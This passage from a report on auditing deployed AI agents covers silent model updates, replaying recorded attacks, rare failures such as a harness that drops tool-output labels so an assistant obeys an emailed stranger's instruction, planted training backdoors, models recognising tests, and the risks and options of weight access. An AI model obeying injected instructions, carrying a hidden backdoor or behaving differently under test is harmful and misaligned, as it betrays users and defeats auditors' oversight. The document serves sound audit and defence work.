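The commissioned result may have been accurate for those 72 scenarios, but it could not reveal anything about others. Another auditor with access to the list could have looked for gaps before an attacker did.

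### Updates without notice

An outside test describes a system on the day of the test, and the provider can change that system without changing its name. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time. At launch in June 2026, flagged requests went to a fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's help page now names Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Results from a June test of flagged biology requests would therefore describe a different model from the one that now answers them.

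Anthropic published that change, but a company can't count on hearing about every adjustment to a filter or hidden instruction. It can look for changes by regularly replaying the same attacks. Suppose it has recorded 50 attacks that all currently fail. If an update gave each one an independent 5% chance of success, replaying the full set once would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. If the update raised each attack's chance to only 1%, that figure would be about 39%. Regular replays can therefore reveal a serious deterioration quickly but will often miss a small one.

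Outside-the-box access helps here because testers with a version number and a record of changes know when to test again and where to look. The system card for Fable 5 has such a record, which lists the replacement of the hidden safeguard two days after the card's publication. An auditor who can run the old and new versions side by side can also check whether a repair worked. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors both sets of weights for this purpose, but for many agent tests, keeping the old version available to query would be enough.

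### Failures with rare triggers

Some failures are too rare to find by random testing. Suppose an agent fails once in a million runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 random tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Nearly every such test would show no failures. But if customers used the agent ten million times, the expected number of failures would be ten. The tester would need about three million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

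Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. Suppose the harness shortens very long conversations and sometimes loses the label that marks an email as tool output. If one run in 10,000 is long enough for this to matter, and the assistant obeys a stranger's instruction in one in 100 of those, the overall failure rate is one in a million. An auditor who has read the harness's code can limit testing to long conversations, and 300 of them give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. This requires access to the harness's source code but not to the model's weights.

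Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Once someone discovers that an agent is vulnerable in long conversations, they can make every hostile email long. The average failure rate in ordinary use would then be a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack.

An automated search can find some triggers from outside, especially if attacks that nearly work score higher than attacks that fail completely. The search gets much less guidance when looking for a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only after a particular phrase. The model may show no sign of the backdoor until the search finds that phrase. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the model's internal activity, where some hidden failures are easier to provoke, and reviewing the training data, where an auditor may find the planted examples. Both methods can also miss a backdoor,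 but neither depends on guessing the phrase.

### What deeper access costs

Access to the weights carries the greatest risk. If they leak, the developer loses trade secrets, and others can run or retrain the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this risk. The developer can let auditors run computations on its servers, though it has to restrict what they get back, because some internal measurements would let them reconstruct the weights. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run the finished tests on the real one.

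Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. This is expensive, but Casper and colleagues note that other industries do it, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest already protect confidential information in financial audits. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. That may be right, but auditors would still add to the risk that employees already pose.

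Testers can also have trouble keeping their questions secret from a developer, which could train a model on them. Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because it would have had to give Anthropic its private questions.

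Auditors can narrow most of the gaps in testing a deployed agent with information that is less sensitive than the model's weights, such as model labels, change records, tool lists and logs of which filter acted. Access to the weights matters more for questions about the model itself, such as whether it has a backdoor or recognises tests. An auditor could reasonably start with the records and ask for white-box access if an important question remains open.

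### Who has deeper access in late 2026

Developers have the most access by far. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its June system card, and its staff could examine the model's internal activity, retrain the model and compare versions. Anthropic also gave some outside evaluators versions of its models from before or after harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testing both versions shows what that training contributes, even if the evaluator can only query them.

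The UK's AI Security Institute was among the outside organisations that tested the model for that system card, and it examined hacking ability, safeguards and alignment. Later independent testers had only the public product, and none could run Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. Government institutes can therefore answer some questions that public testers can't, but access to an unreleased version doesn't necessarily include access to its weights.

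Companies that deploy agents control the harness, the tools and the logs, and can inspect all of these even when the model is closed. If they run a model whose weights are public, they can also have white-box access to the model. They may lack the expertise to use that access, but they can hire an auditor without the developer's permission.

The law does little to help outside auditors. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law requires some companies to assess the risks of processing personal data but doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets. In the US Congress, three major proposals on the most advanced AI were under discussion in early December 2026, and none was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government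 evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators' usefulness would depend on whether they could inspect weights, filters and logs, or only query the model.
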